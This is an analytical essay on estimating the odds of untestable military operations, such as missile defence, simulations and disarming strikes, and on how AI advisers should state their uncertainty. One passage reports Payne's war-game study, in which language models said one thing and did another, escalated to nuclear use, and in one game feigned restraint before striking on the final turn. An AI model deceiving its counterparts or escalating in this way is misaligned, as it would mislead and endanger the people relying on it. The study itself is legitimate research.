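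Engineers could then predict how far missiles would miss on a route that none had flown. Let μ be the list of average errors, and let Σ describe how the errors vary from one missile to another. Engineers use the physics of the new route to calculate a matrix A, which gives the effect of each error on the point of impact. The predicted average miss is Aμ and the predicted spread is AΣAᵀ. Garwin said nobody had done this calculation.

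Payne and Feltquate report that the model correctly predicted a leftward bias for a group of medium-range flights and a rightward bias for a group of short-range ones. If the Navy had also used those flights to fit the model, the agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

The method can also show when tests have left something out. After twelve flights over medium and long ranges, the Navy wanted a prediction for a short flight on a very low path, and the calculated uncertainty was huge. The earlier flights had revealed only the sum of two gyroscope errors, but the new prediction depended on their difference. If the sum was 10 units, the errors could have been 5 and 5, with a difference of 0, or 30 and −20, with a difference of 50. More flights along the old paths could not have distinguished between these cases.

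*The Systems Analysis, Test, and Evaluation of Strategic Systems* (Levy, 2005) reports that by 2005 engineers had used the tracking system to analyse more than 180 flights, about 100 of them by Trident II missiles. Levy helped develop the method, but he doesn't present it as a replacement for testing. He writes that a few successes show only that success is possible, and that "simulations per se provide no new information".

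This answers much of the dispute about flight paths. An attacker can learn a good deal about its own missiles on routes it has never used, if the model includes every error that matters. But it can't put instruments on the enemy's silos. Bunn and Tsipis thought the strength of the silos might be the attacker's largest uncertainty, since even the United States had never exposed one of its own to a nuclear explosion. They also pointed out that an attack would need several hundred people to act on time, in circumstances nobody had experienced.

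### How to count a missile-defence test

Levy wanted engineers to assess missile defence by combining detailed tests of the parts with the few available tests of the whole system. Public debate has mostly been about hits and misses, and even those are hard to count.

In 2002 Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, the head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that interceptors had hit their targets in 88% of the tests that reached the "endgame". The endgame is the final phase, when the interceptor's kill vehicle separates from its rocket and steers itself into the target. Lewis and Gronlund, in *Debunking the Missile Defense Agency's 'Endgame Success' Argument*, examined almost the same tests and got much lower figures.

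| Tests included | Hits | Tests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the endgame, by Kadish's count | 22 | 25 | 88% |
| Reached the endgame, by Lewis and Gronlund's count | 22 | 31 | 71% |
| Reached the endgame, midcourse systems only | 11 | 18 | 61% |
| All tests of midcourse systems | 11 | 27 | 41% |

Midcourse systems intercept missiles above the atmosphere and work quite differently from the short-range systems that Kadish included. The last two rows show how a success rate for one phase can mislead. Of the 27 midcourse tests, 18 reached the endgame (67%), and 11 of those 18 hit the target (61%). A defence has to succeed in both phases, so the overall success rate was 41% (0.67 × 0.61).

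Kadish left out the early failures because, he said, they came from poor quality control, not from the difficulty of hitting a missile in space. Leaving them out would be fair if the agency had eliminated such faults, but Lewis and Gronlund found quality-control errors in every phase, including the endgame. Some cases were also hard to classify. In a 1995 test, the kill vehicle separated in the right place but had no electrical power, and it missed by 167 metres. Lewis and Gronlund counted this as an endgame failure but acknowledged that others might not.

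In October 2025 there was a similar argument over *A House of Dynamite*, a film in which two interceptors fail to stop a single nuclear missile. The interceptors belong to Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the system in Alaska and California that protects the United States against long-range missiles. In an internal memo, the Missile Defense Agency objected that its interceptors had "displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". Senator Markey (2025) replied in a letter to the defence secretary that, by the American Physical Society's count, the system had succeeded in 55% of 20 tests since 1999.

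Both figures are consistent with the record. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* lists 12 hits, 8 misses and one test in which the target malfunctioned and the interceptor never launched. The last four tests, in 2014, 2017, 2019 and 2023, were all hits. But four successes establish with 95% confidence only that reliability is at least 47%, even against targets like those in the tests.

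The alliance divides the 12 hits by all 21 tests to get a success rate of 57%. Leaving out the test in which the target malfunctioned would raise the rate to 60%. *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (Grego, 2025) points out that the agency counts a 2006 test as a hit, although the Pentagon's own test office scored it as "no kill" because the interceptor struck only a glancing blow. Counting that test as a miss lowers the 60% to 55%.

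The agency had announced the 2006 flight as a test of sensors, not as an attempt to intercept anything, according to Spinardi (2008) in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*. A hit could therefore count as a success even though a miss might not have counted as a failure. The alliance's list also lowers the score by counting as a miss a December 2004 test that did not have interception as an objective.

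Defenders of the programme object to judging it by its average. In *Missile Defenses*, Dodge (2013) argues that failed tests are valuable because they expose faults that engineers can fix. The Polaris submarine missile failed in 12 of 17 early tests, yet the Navy deployed it and later used much of its technology in Trident. She also cites Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's test director, who told Congress that modelling and simulation alone would not have found the faults that recent tests had exposed.

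A fault that engineers have fixed shouldn't count against the new design. But the new design has only a short test record, and the deployed interceptors may not use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups*, which covers problems in the 2018 financial year, notes that 20 of the 44 deployed interceptors still carried an older kill vehicle. Neither the perfect recent record nor the 55% average gave the odds for that mix of designs.

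None of these counts shows whether interceptors would fail together. If each has a 55% chance of hitting and the misses are independent, two interceptors will both miss about 20% of the time. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from 0 to 45%. The alliance's list contains only one GMD test, in 2019, in which the agency fired two interceptors at the same target. Both hit, so the test produced no misses that might have had a shared cause.

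In three tests, in 2000, 2002 and 2013, the kill vehicle failed to separate from its rocket. Spinardi traces the 2002 failure to an electronic circuit pin that broke after vibration had weakened it. Earlier successful flights had not exposed the weakness because they carried foam to reduce the vibration. Any interceptor with the same circuit and no foam would have been at risk of the same failure.

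### How realistic the tests were

Spinardi explains why missile-defence tests have often been easy. They are "public experiments", which have to help engineers improve the system and also persuade Congress and voters that it works. Engineers learn more from a demanding test, but it is more likely to fail in public.

In 1997 and 1998 the programme flew two kill vehicles past groups of objects that included balloons of several sizes and decoys shaped like warheads. It used fewer and simpler decoys in later tests. Critics said this was because the kill vehicle could not tell realistic decoys from a warhead. Lewis and Grego (2021), in *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests*, list one large balloon as the decoy in the 2001 tests, and one large and two small balloons in 2002. The Pentagon's test director, Philip Coyle, told Congress in 2000 that the kill vehicle could easily distinguish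 the large balloon from the target.

The defenders also typically knew when the target would arrive and from which direction. The target carried a satellite-navigation transmitter or a radar beacon because no suitable radar could track the early part of its flight without one.

Kadish sensibly started with easy tests, because if engineers added every difficulty at once and the interceptor missed, they would struggle to find out why. He planned to make the tests harder step by step. But in December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the first interceptors into service by 2004, well before the tests were realistic. His officials argued that the United States would learn by deploying the system and improving it later, and that a limited defence was better than none.

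Spinardi found that deployment hindered learning. After failures in 2002, 2004 and 2005, a review team told the agency to make successful tests a priority, partly because successes would discourage enemies from building missiles. The next round of tests began with simpler objectives. An adviser that saw only the hits and misses could wrongly conclude that the system had improved, when the tests had become easier.

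Some later tests were harder. In 2017 GMD intercepted an intercontinental-class missile target for the first time. Vice Admiral Jim Syring, then head of the agency, said the test was realistic and replicated a threat that worried the agency (Defense Daily, *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*). Grego, a long-standing critic of the system, maintains that no test has included countermeasures that would really challenge it. When people quote a figure for effectiveness, she asks, "effectiveness against what?" Both could be right if the threat that worried the agency was a missile with only simple countermeasures.

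### The American record in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is more cautious than the agency's memo. Its 2026 report on the 2025 financial year, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, credits GMD with a demonstrated ability to defend the country against "a small number" of missiles with "simple countermeasures" if all the supporting sensors are working. The report gives no probability of success. It also notes that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to reproduce a real attack, and that the tests have included too few kinds of countermeasures and sizes of attack.

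The office lists no live GMD interception for that year. In June 2025 a new radar tracked a target that resembled an intercontinental missile and passed the data to GMD, which simulated the interception. This tested the connection between the radar and the rest of the system, but GMD launched no interceptor.

The agency had also been developing a simulation of the entire missile-defence system, from detection to interception. It removed the funding in 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E considers it impossible to fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. The previous year's edition of DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* had already described the existing models as "not adequate to conduct operational assessments".

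Defences against shorter-range missiles have now faced real attacks. American ships and ground-based interceptors helped to defend Israel against Iranian missiles in 2024 and 2025, and Patriot batteries defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against an Iranian salvo. The agency used its analysis of real attacks to improve its software and identify features that its test programme lacked. But these battles involved different interceptors and shorter-range missiles, so they provide little evidence of how GMD would perform. Even for Patriot, the test office could not assess the results itself, because it lacked access to the Army's data.

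The newest American tests are again mostly tests of parts. Golden Dome, the much larger missile shield that the government is now building, had its first large-scale tests in 2026, which concentrated on software and on the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The Next Generation Interceptor, which is meant to strengthen GMD and was delayed 18 months by motor problems, passed two important tests ahead of a design review, according to Novelly's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026). If it proves more reliable than the old interceptor, each shot will have a better chance of hitting, but how much a second or third shot adds will still depend on the faults the interceptors share.

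## Why simulations make estimates look surer than they are

Planners often simulate operations they cannot test. A computer can simulate an attack by 500 missiles, give the interceptors a shared fault in some runs but not in others, and count how often the defence holds. This combines the parts, which separate tests cannot do. But the result can look far more certain than it is, because it only shows what would happen if the simulation's assumptions were true.

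### What a million runs can settle

Suppose planners run a simulation of an operation a million times, and the operation succeeds in 980,000 of the runs. The runs differ because the computer draws chance events at random, such as whether each engine starts. If a share p of n runs succeed, the standard error (the typical error due to the luck of the draw) is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a simulated operation succeeds in 98% of runs, the standard error of that estimate is 1.4 percentage points for 100 runs and 0.014 points for a million. With a million runs, the planners can be 95% confident that the simulation's true success rate is between 97.97% and 98.03%.

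The planners can't be nearly as confident about the operation. As with the malicious code tested on a copy of the enemy's network, more runs don't show whether the simulation matches reality. If the simulation includes 10 decoys and the enemy has 40, the true success rate might be 60%, but further runs will only bring the estimate closer to 98%. The planners should vary the number of decoys from run to run, but they can vary only the things they have thought to include.

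Engineers therefore verify a program by checking that it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by checking how well those equations describe the world. A program that ignores air resistance could calculate the fall of a feather to twelve decimal places and pass verification, but it would fail validation because real feathers fall more slowly. Planners can verify a simulation of any operation with a computer and some mathematics. To validate it, they need observations of the real operation, and nobody has ever observed a disarming strike.

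### Why fitting the data is not enough

Planners have some observations from tests of the parts, and they can check that the simulation reproduces them. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz explained why such a match is weaker evidence than it seems. They were writing about models of such things as groundwater and climate, and they argued that something can be verified, meaning shown to be true, only in a closed system such as arithmetic, where nothing outside the system can affect the answer.

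Groundwater is an open system. Nobody can measure all the rock between two boreholes, so modellers fill the gaps with assumptions. Several models may then fit the same measurements, and a model may fit because two of its errors cancel out. A match between prediction and observation confirms a model to some degree but never proves it. Oreskes and her colleagues concluded that such models are mainly useful for guiding thinking. A war is at least as open a system, and it also involves an enemy who wants the attacker's assumptions to be false.

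A model doesn't have to be true, only accurate enough for a particular use. Weather models simplify the atmosphere in many ways, yet people rightly rely on them because forecasters find out every day how wrong yesterday's forecast was. Planners of a disarming strike have no such feedback.

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan showed how to include a model's errors in its predictions in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). (By calibration they mean fitting a model to data, not the calibration of forecasts.) Leaving out a scaling factor, their equation is

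observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here η is the simulation's output, x is the conditions, such as the number of incoming missiles, θ is the set of constants that modellers have to estimate, and ε is measurement error. The term δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the gap between simulation and reality that remains even when all the simulation's inputs are right. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ(x) as an unknown smooth curve and estimate it from the differences between the simulation and the observations.

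Correcting a simulation by its errors in past tests works well in conditions like those tested, but much less well far outside them. Suppose a missile-defence simulation overstates the hit rate by 2 percentage points in tests with 5 targets and by 4 points in tests with 10. If the error grows in proportion to the number of targets, it will be 40 points with 100 targets. If it levels off soon after 10 targets, it may be only 5. If the defence's computer can't track more than 50 objects, the defence may collapse. The tests fit all three possibilities equally well.

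Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan examined this problem in 2014 with a model of a simple machine that ignored friction. When they didn't account for the discrepancy between the model and the machine, more data made them more certain of a wrong value for the machine's efficiency. Adding a discrepancy term corrected the predictions within the range of the data, but to recover the true efficiency they also had to supply realistic information about how the model was wrong.

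For a nuclear operation, somebody has to supply that information by judgement. *Observations on the Impact of Uncertainty in Strategic Analysis* (Sienkiewicz, 1979) points out that analysts make assumptions about everything from weapons to the behaviour of national leaders, because they could not calculate a result otherwise. A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons may not be able to make the same assumptions.

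### Allowing for a faulty simulation

An adviser can make a rough allowance for all this without knowing what is wrong with the simulation, using the same kind of sum that gave 68% for the malicious code. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

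P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

"Probing the Improbable" is mainly about disasters with tiny calculated probabilities, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. For those, the possibility that the argument is flawed usually raises the estimate. According to the paper, the same possibility lowers very high estimates.

Suppose a simulation gives an operation a 98% chance of success, and the adviser thinks there is an 80% chance that the simulation is sound. The chance that the simulation is sound and the operation succeeds is 0.98 × 0.8, or 78.4%. The overall chance of success is 78.4% plus 0.2 times the chance that the operation succeeds if the simulation is unsound.

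| Chance of success if the simulation is unsound | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 82.4% |
| 50% | 88.4% |
| 100% | 98.4% |

At 50%, the overall chance of failure is 11.6%, almost six times the simulation's 2%. A better result from the same simulation would hardly help. Even if the simulation gave a 100% chance of success, the overall chance of success would be only 90%, and the adviser would need to be 96% sure that the simulation was sound to raise it to 98%.

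The lower rows of the table are probably too favourable. Planners usually compare many plans and choose the one that does best in the simulation. That plan may do best partly because the simulation's faults happen to make it look better, so discovering a fault is more likely to count against the plan than for it.

### Where the 80% could come from

Ord and colleagues say that soundness requires an adequate theory, a model that applies the theory adequately, and correct calculations. An adviser might give these probabilities of 99%, 85% and 95%, which multiply to about 80%. For an untestable operation, the model is likely to be the weakest of the three, because physicists understand how missiles fly much better than anyone understands a rival's secret arrangements.

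There is some evidence about how often experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a check that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time. Many such errors are harmless, so these figures can't simply replace the 95% for calculations.

The best-known failure of a nuclear model is the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The designers were expert physicists who understood the theory and knew the stakes were high, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

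An adviser would learn more from the track record of the people who built the simulation, by counting how often the first real trial of something they had simulated forced them to change the model. This raises the reference class problem again, because that record includes only simulations that somebody was able to test, which excludes simulations of entire wars.

So the 80% is partly a judgement, and another adviser might reasonably say 60% or 90%. But leaving the factor out amounts to setting it at 100%, which is harder to defend than any of those figures. Ord and colleagues argue that even crude estimates should change how people see a calculated risk.

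The formula also treats a simulation as either sound or unsound, but one that is wrong by three percentage points may be good enough for one decision and useless for another. If the builders have already widened their estimate to allow for a particular fault, the adviser should not deduct for it again.

A second simulation can help if its faults are independent of the first one's. If each has a 20% chance of being unsound, there is a 4% chance that both are. But two simulations that rely on the same intelligence about the enemy would share its mistakes, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence that either is sound.

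### Safeguard's simulated battles

The United States built the Safeguard missile defence in the 1970s to protect missile silos in North Dakota. Its Sprint and Spartan interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so each firing might partly blind the system's own radars. *SAFEGUARD System Evaluation*, an engineering account of the programme, says the engineers evaluated the system "primarily through simulation" and used tests to validate the models.

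They had a test site on Meck Island in the Pacific, where they fired interceptors at real missiles. But they could not stage an attack of the size they feared or set off nuclear explosions in the sky. The site also lacked one of the system's two main radars and the software for planning a battle. It had four launch cells for Sprint and two for Spartan, roughly a tenth as many as the planned system.

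The engineers ran 70 missions and listed 12 as failures, four of which they blamed on the targets. They chose difficult interceptions on purpose, because an interceptor with power to spare could hide other errors. The flights exposed faults in the simulations. In five of the first six Spartan flights the engineers analysed, the missile left the atmosphere significantly more slowly than the model had predicted. After they corrected the model, it predicted the later flights adequately.

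Tests could not correct the battle simulations in this way. To check battle planning, the engineers connected the real computers to a machine that simulated a heavy attack and its nuclear effects, and they took the pass marks from another simulation. This was a sensible way to find programming errors, but the system would still have passed if both simulations had misrepresented nuclear effects in the same way.

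The engineers also redesigned how the system would behave when it had too many objects to track. The schedule left no time to test this fully, so it went into the software as an "untested capability".

### Certifying warheads without exploding them

American weapons laboratories face a similar problem, but they have much better data. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, but the laboratories still have to say every year whether its warheads would work. They do this with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties.

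Engineers identify the stages that a warhead must pass through to work. For each stage, they estimate the margin, M, which is the expected performance minus the minimum required, and the uncertainty, U. They want M/U to be comfortably above 1. For example, if a stage needs 80 units of energy and the simulation predicts 100, the margin is 20. With an uncertainty of 8 units, M/U is 2.5. If the engineers then find a possible model error of 15 units and add it directly to the uncertainty, U rises to 23 and M/U falls to 0.87.

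This makes the engineers state how much room for error they have, which a bare success rate conceals. But the ratio is not a probability, and a leader who hears only "2.5" can't tell how likely the stage is to fall short without knowing how U is defined. If the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 2.5 means that the stage will fall short about once in 160 times if U is one standard deviation, but about once in 3.5 million times if U is two.

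Outside reviewers have supported the method but criticised how the laboratories used it. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the laboratories still differed over how to define and calculate the uncertainties. In 2009 a National Research Council committee judged the method "sound and valuable". The committee also wanted the laboratories to develop the method further and document their uncertainties better, and recognised that they would continue to rely on expert judgement.

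The laboratories also have the results of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, and they can check whether a simulation reproduces those explosions. Most of today's warheads are close to tested designs, so the simulations have to extrapolate from a tested warhead to an older or slightly altered one. No disarming strike has ever happened, so a simulation of one would have to predict the whole operation from tests of its parts.

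### What the Fordow strike settled

In June 2025 American bombers attacked Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. It was the first combat use of the largest American bunker-busting bomb. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that officials had studied the plant for more than 15 years. He added that the bomb programme had done so much modelling and simulation that it had secretly been the country's biggest user of supercomputer time.

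The attack did not settle whether the modelling was right. Caine said that the bombs had hit their intended points and worked as designed, but he left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies, and disagreement began at once. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. In a leaked early assessment, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts estimated, with low confidence, that it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only months. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years.

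More than a year later, some of this was still unclear. Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had been unable to inspect the damaged sites and had no information about Iran's enriched uranium. Experts quoted in August in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought key sites were badly damaged, but that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to 10 bombs after further processing. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that in October the head of the IAEA said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the sites. He was still concerned about a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

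An adviser who had given the strike a 90% chance of success would score differently depending on what "success" meant. If it meant that the bombs would work, the adviser was probably right. If it meant putting the plant out of action for a year, the lack of repairs suggests that the adviser was right again. If it meant delaying the whole programme for years, the answer is disputed, and if it meant eliminating the uranium, the adviser was probably wrong. Nobody could have worked out from the physics of bombs and rock where Iran would keep its uranium or what it would do next. The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites again in 2026, so inspectors may never be able to fully separate the damage from the two campaigns.

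### When the adviser builds its own simulation

An AI adviser can choose the assumptions for a simulation, write the program, run it and summarise the results. This should make the program easier to check, because the adviser can write it twice in different ways and compare the answers, but it doesn't supply the missing observations. A person who reviews a colleague's simulation may notice a strange assumption, whereas an adviser that reviews its own work may find the assumption as reasonable as it did the first time. A second copy of the same AI could easily overlook the same problem.

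Suppose the adviser builds 20 versions of a simulation that all fit the test data, and their estimates of the operation's chance of success range from 35% to 98%. A leader who sees all 20 will learn that the data are consistent with very different chances of success. But a staff that favours the operation may question each disappointing version, ask for changes and stop at 98%. Ord and colleagues describe this tendency to reach the desired answer as expectation bias. A leader who sees only the last version, with its million runs, cannot detect it.

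In a war game, the AI also has to simulate what people would decide. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay says he thinks such games can help leaders consider more possibilities. He gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, then has it play out a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times. Human staffs can examine only a handful of scenarios, but he expects AI analysts to examine millions. He says the aim is exploration rather than prediction.

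An adviser can point out a danger that the staff has missed without giving a probability. The concern is that people will treat guesses as instructions. If a crisis escalates in 300 of 500 simulated games, a tired official may conclude that war is 60% likely, when 60% is only how often one model produced that outcome from the material it was given. The staff may then write the most common outcome into its plans, and a rival who sees the new preparations may take them as a sign of attack.

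Keay's own article shows how easily exploratory results can be treated as evidence. He reports that nuclear weapons tended to appear in his games when a side was about to lose a regional war, and that their use often stayed limited. He takes this as support for a view of how real nuclear wars would go, and adds that human exercises led him to similar conclusions. But he had built lessons from such exercises into the simulation, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

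### What the rules of a war game can decide

The best-known games of this kind are in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led imaginary nuclear powers in 21 games that lasted 329 turns in all. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

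At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the level of threats against cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up. GPT-5.2 reached battlefield nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

The rules gave the models strong reasons to behave like this. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Threats to attack cities counted in full only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, each leader's instructions included the claims that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that followed these incentives would use nuclear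 weapons often, even if it might advise a real president differently.

*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions another rule, which gave each action at nuclear levels a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one. This rule caused two of the three all-out wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial, but points out that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. In one game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use in 40 turns. So the rules didn't determine the result. The games are good evidence that models differ and that a deadline can change how one behaves, but poor evidence about how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Another million games would give a more precise figure than 95%, but that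 figure would still depend on how Payne awarded territory.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) objects more broadly that no leader would hand a decision about nuclear war to an AI or blindly follow its advice, that no data from nuclear wars exist to train one, and that overconfident humans are the greater danger. Payne agrees that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles. But he told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. The combination of an overconfident leader and a simulation that seems to prove him right may be more dangerous than either alone.

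One of Payne's games also shows how a model of an enemy can fit the earlier evidence and still fail at a decisive moment. GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, often threatening more than it did. Gemini predicted from this pattern that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold on turn 19, the last turn played. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

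## A single number, a range, words or a refusal

An adviser that has allowed for shared faults and a faulty simulation still has to decide how to state its conclusion. The leader may remember only one sentence of the answer, and a badly chosen one can mislead the leader even when the analysis is good.

In an invented case, a country's leader asks an AI adviser whether a missile defence that has never faced a real attack would stop all five missiles if a hostile neighbour fired them. Tests of the parts and a simulation suggest a 90% chance if the sensors can tell the neighbour's warheads from its decoys. The adviser puts the chance at 20% if they can't. It thinks there is a 60% chance that they can, so its overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%.

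Experts disagree about two of these figures. Their estimates range from 40% to 80% for the chance that the sensors can cope, and from 10% to 40% for the chance of success if they can't. The two lowest estimates together give an overall chance of success of 42%, and the two highest give 80%.

The adviser could report all this in at least six ways.

| Form | What the adviser says |
|---|---|
| Point probability | "The chance of stopping all five is 62%." |
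| Range | "The chance is between 42% and 80%." |
| Verbal term | "The defence will probably stop all five." |
| Likelihood with a separate rating of the evidence | "The defence is likely to stop all five. Confidence in this judgement is low." |
| Conditional | "The chance is 90% if the sensors see what we assume." |
| Refusal | "The evidence does not support an estimate." |

A leader might rely on the defence after hearing "90%" with a condition attached, but not after hearing "between 42% and 80%", although both statements come from the same analysis.

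### The Bay of Pigs

The standard argument against vague words uses an example from early 1961. The CIA was planning to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, and President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, to evaluate the plan. In a memo of 3 February, they concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) traces how people read that phrase. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said that the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. He had meant "fair" as a warning, like a grade of C. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, understood it that way. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, thought the plan should have worked. Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it, and after the invasion collapsed in April he wondered why nobody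 had warned him.

"A fair chance" is still ambiguous. The forecasting company Good Judgment asks people at its workshops what probability the phrase conveys. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports answers from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, twice Gray's figure.

The rest of the memo was more careful than its most famous phrase. The chiefs wrote that the air attack should succeed if it achieved surprise and if the estimates of Cuba's air defences were correct, and that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces. They also warned that their view of the exiles' fighting ability rested on second- and third-hand reports. But they gave no probability for any of these conditions or for the operation as a whole. A reader who finds each condition reasonable can easily miss that three independent conditions with a 70% chance each would all hold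 only 34% of the time.

In March the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, so the chiefs' "fair chance" applied to an operation that nobody carried out.

A number might not have stopped the invasion. McNamara knew that the chiefs thought success unlikely, but he believed the United States would never get a better opportunity to remove Castro. Given a number, Kennedy could still have approved the invasion, but he would have known how unlikely the chiefs thought it was to succeed.

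### What numbers do to the people who use them

Many intelligence officers resist numbers because they fear that numbers look more scientific than they are. A 2007 American intelligence estimate on Iraq defended its vague wording by saying that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and about 3,000 people recruited online. In the first of two experiments, participants read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue. Some saw the odds in words ("likely") and others in numbers ("65 percent"). If numbers create an illusion of rigour, they should make people bolder.

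In one group of 199 officials, those who saw numbers supported a rescue with middling odds less than those who saw words, with average support of 4.52 out of 7 compared with 5.33. They also gave more support to waiting for more information, averaging 4.11 compared with 3.14. Another group of 208 officials judged three kinds of operation, and numbers lowered their average support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Among the online participants, numbers lowered it by 0.45 points.

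The experiment is good evidence that numbers don't make officials reckless, and weaker evidence that they make officials cautious. The officials may have read "likely" as meaning more than 65%, in which case the number corrected a misunderstanding. The hostage scenario was also hypothetical, and nobody was pressing the officials to act.

Numbers had a drawback for people who had to produce them. In the second experiment, participants judged how likely various statements were to be true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose among seven verbal terms, and the difference was greatest among the poorest judges. One possible reason is that a person who feels nearly sure starts at 100% and comes down only to 95%, whereas "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%. Only tests on an AI adviser can show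 whether it is also more overconfident when it answers in percentages.

Numbers can also confuse the person who receives them. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the head of the CIA unit tracking him put the chance that he was there at 95%. The agency's deputy director said about 60%, and teams told to argue the sceptical side went as low as 30% or 40%. Friedman writes that Obama reportedly said the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". Obama could not tell from the percentages alone why his advisers disagreed. In the invented case, one expert might say 42% and another 80% because they disagree about how well the sensors handle decoys. The leader can learn this only if the experts break down their estimates.

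An estimate can also have too many digits. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on ethics and nuclear weapons, opens with a fictional AI adviser that recommends a nuclear strike with "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness". The decimal place implies that the adviser can tell 73.7% from 73.6%. When the experts' answers are 38 points apart, even 62% is too precise, and "about 60%" is almost as accurate. If 62% were exactly right, saying 60% would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.02², or 0.0004. If the adviser said "likely" and the leader took it to mean 80%, the leader's estimate would be worse by 0.18², or about 0.03.

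On questions that do have answers, forecasts become less accurate when words replace numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues found this consistently when they replaced the numbers in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts with broader categories like those intelligence analysts use. The result supports giving a number instead of a word, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the odds of an untestable operation to the nearest percentage point.

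### Two official scales

American intelligence agencies and the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) both express uncertainty in words with fixed meanings. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets out their rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The IPCC's rules are in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

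| ICD 203 | Probability | Climate panel | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

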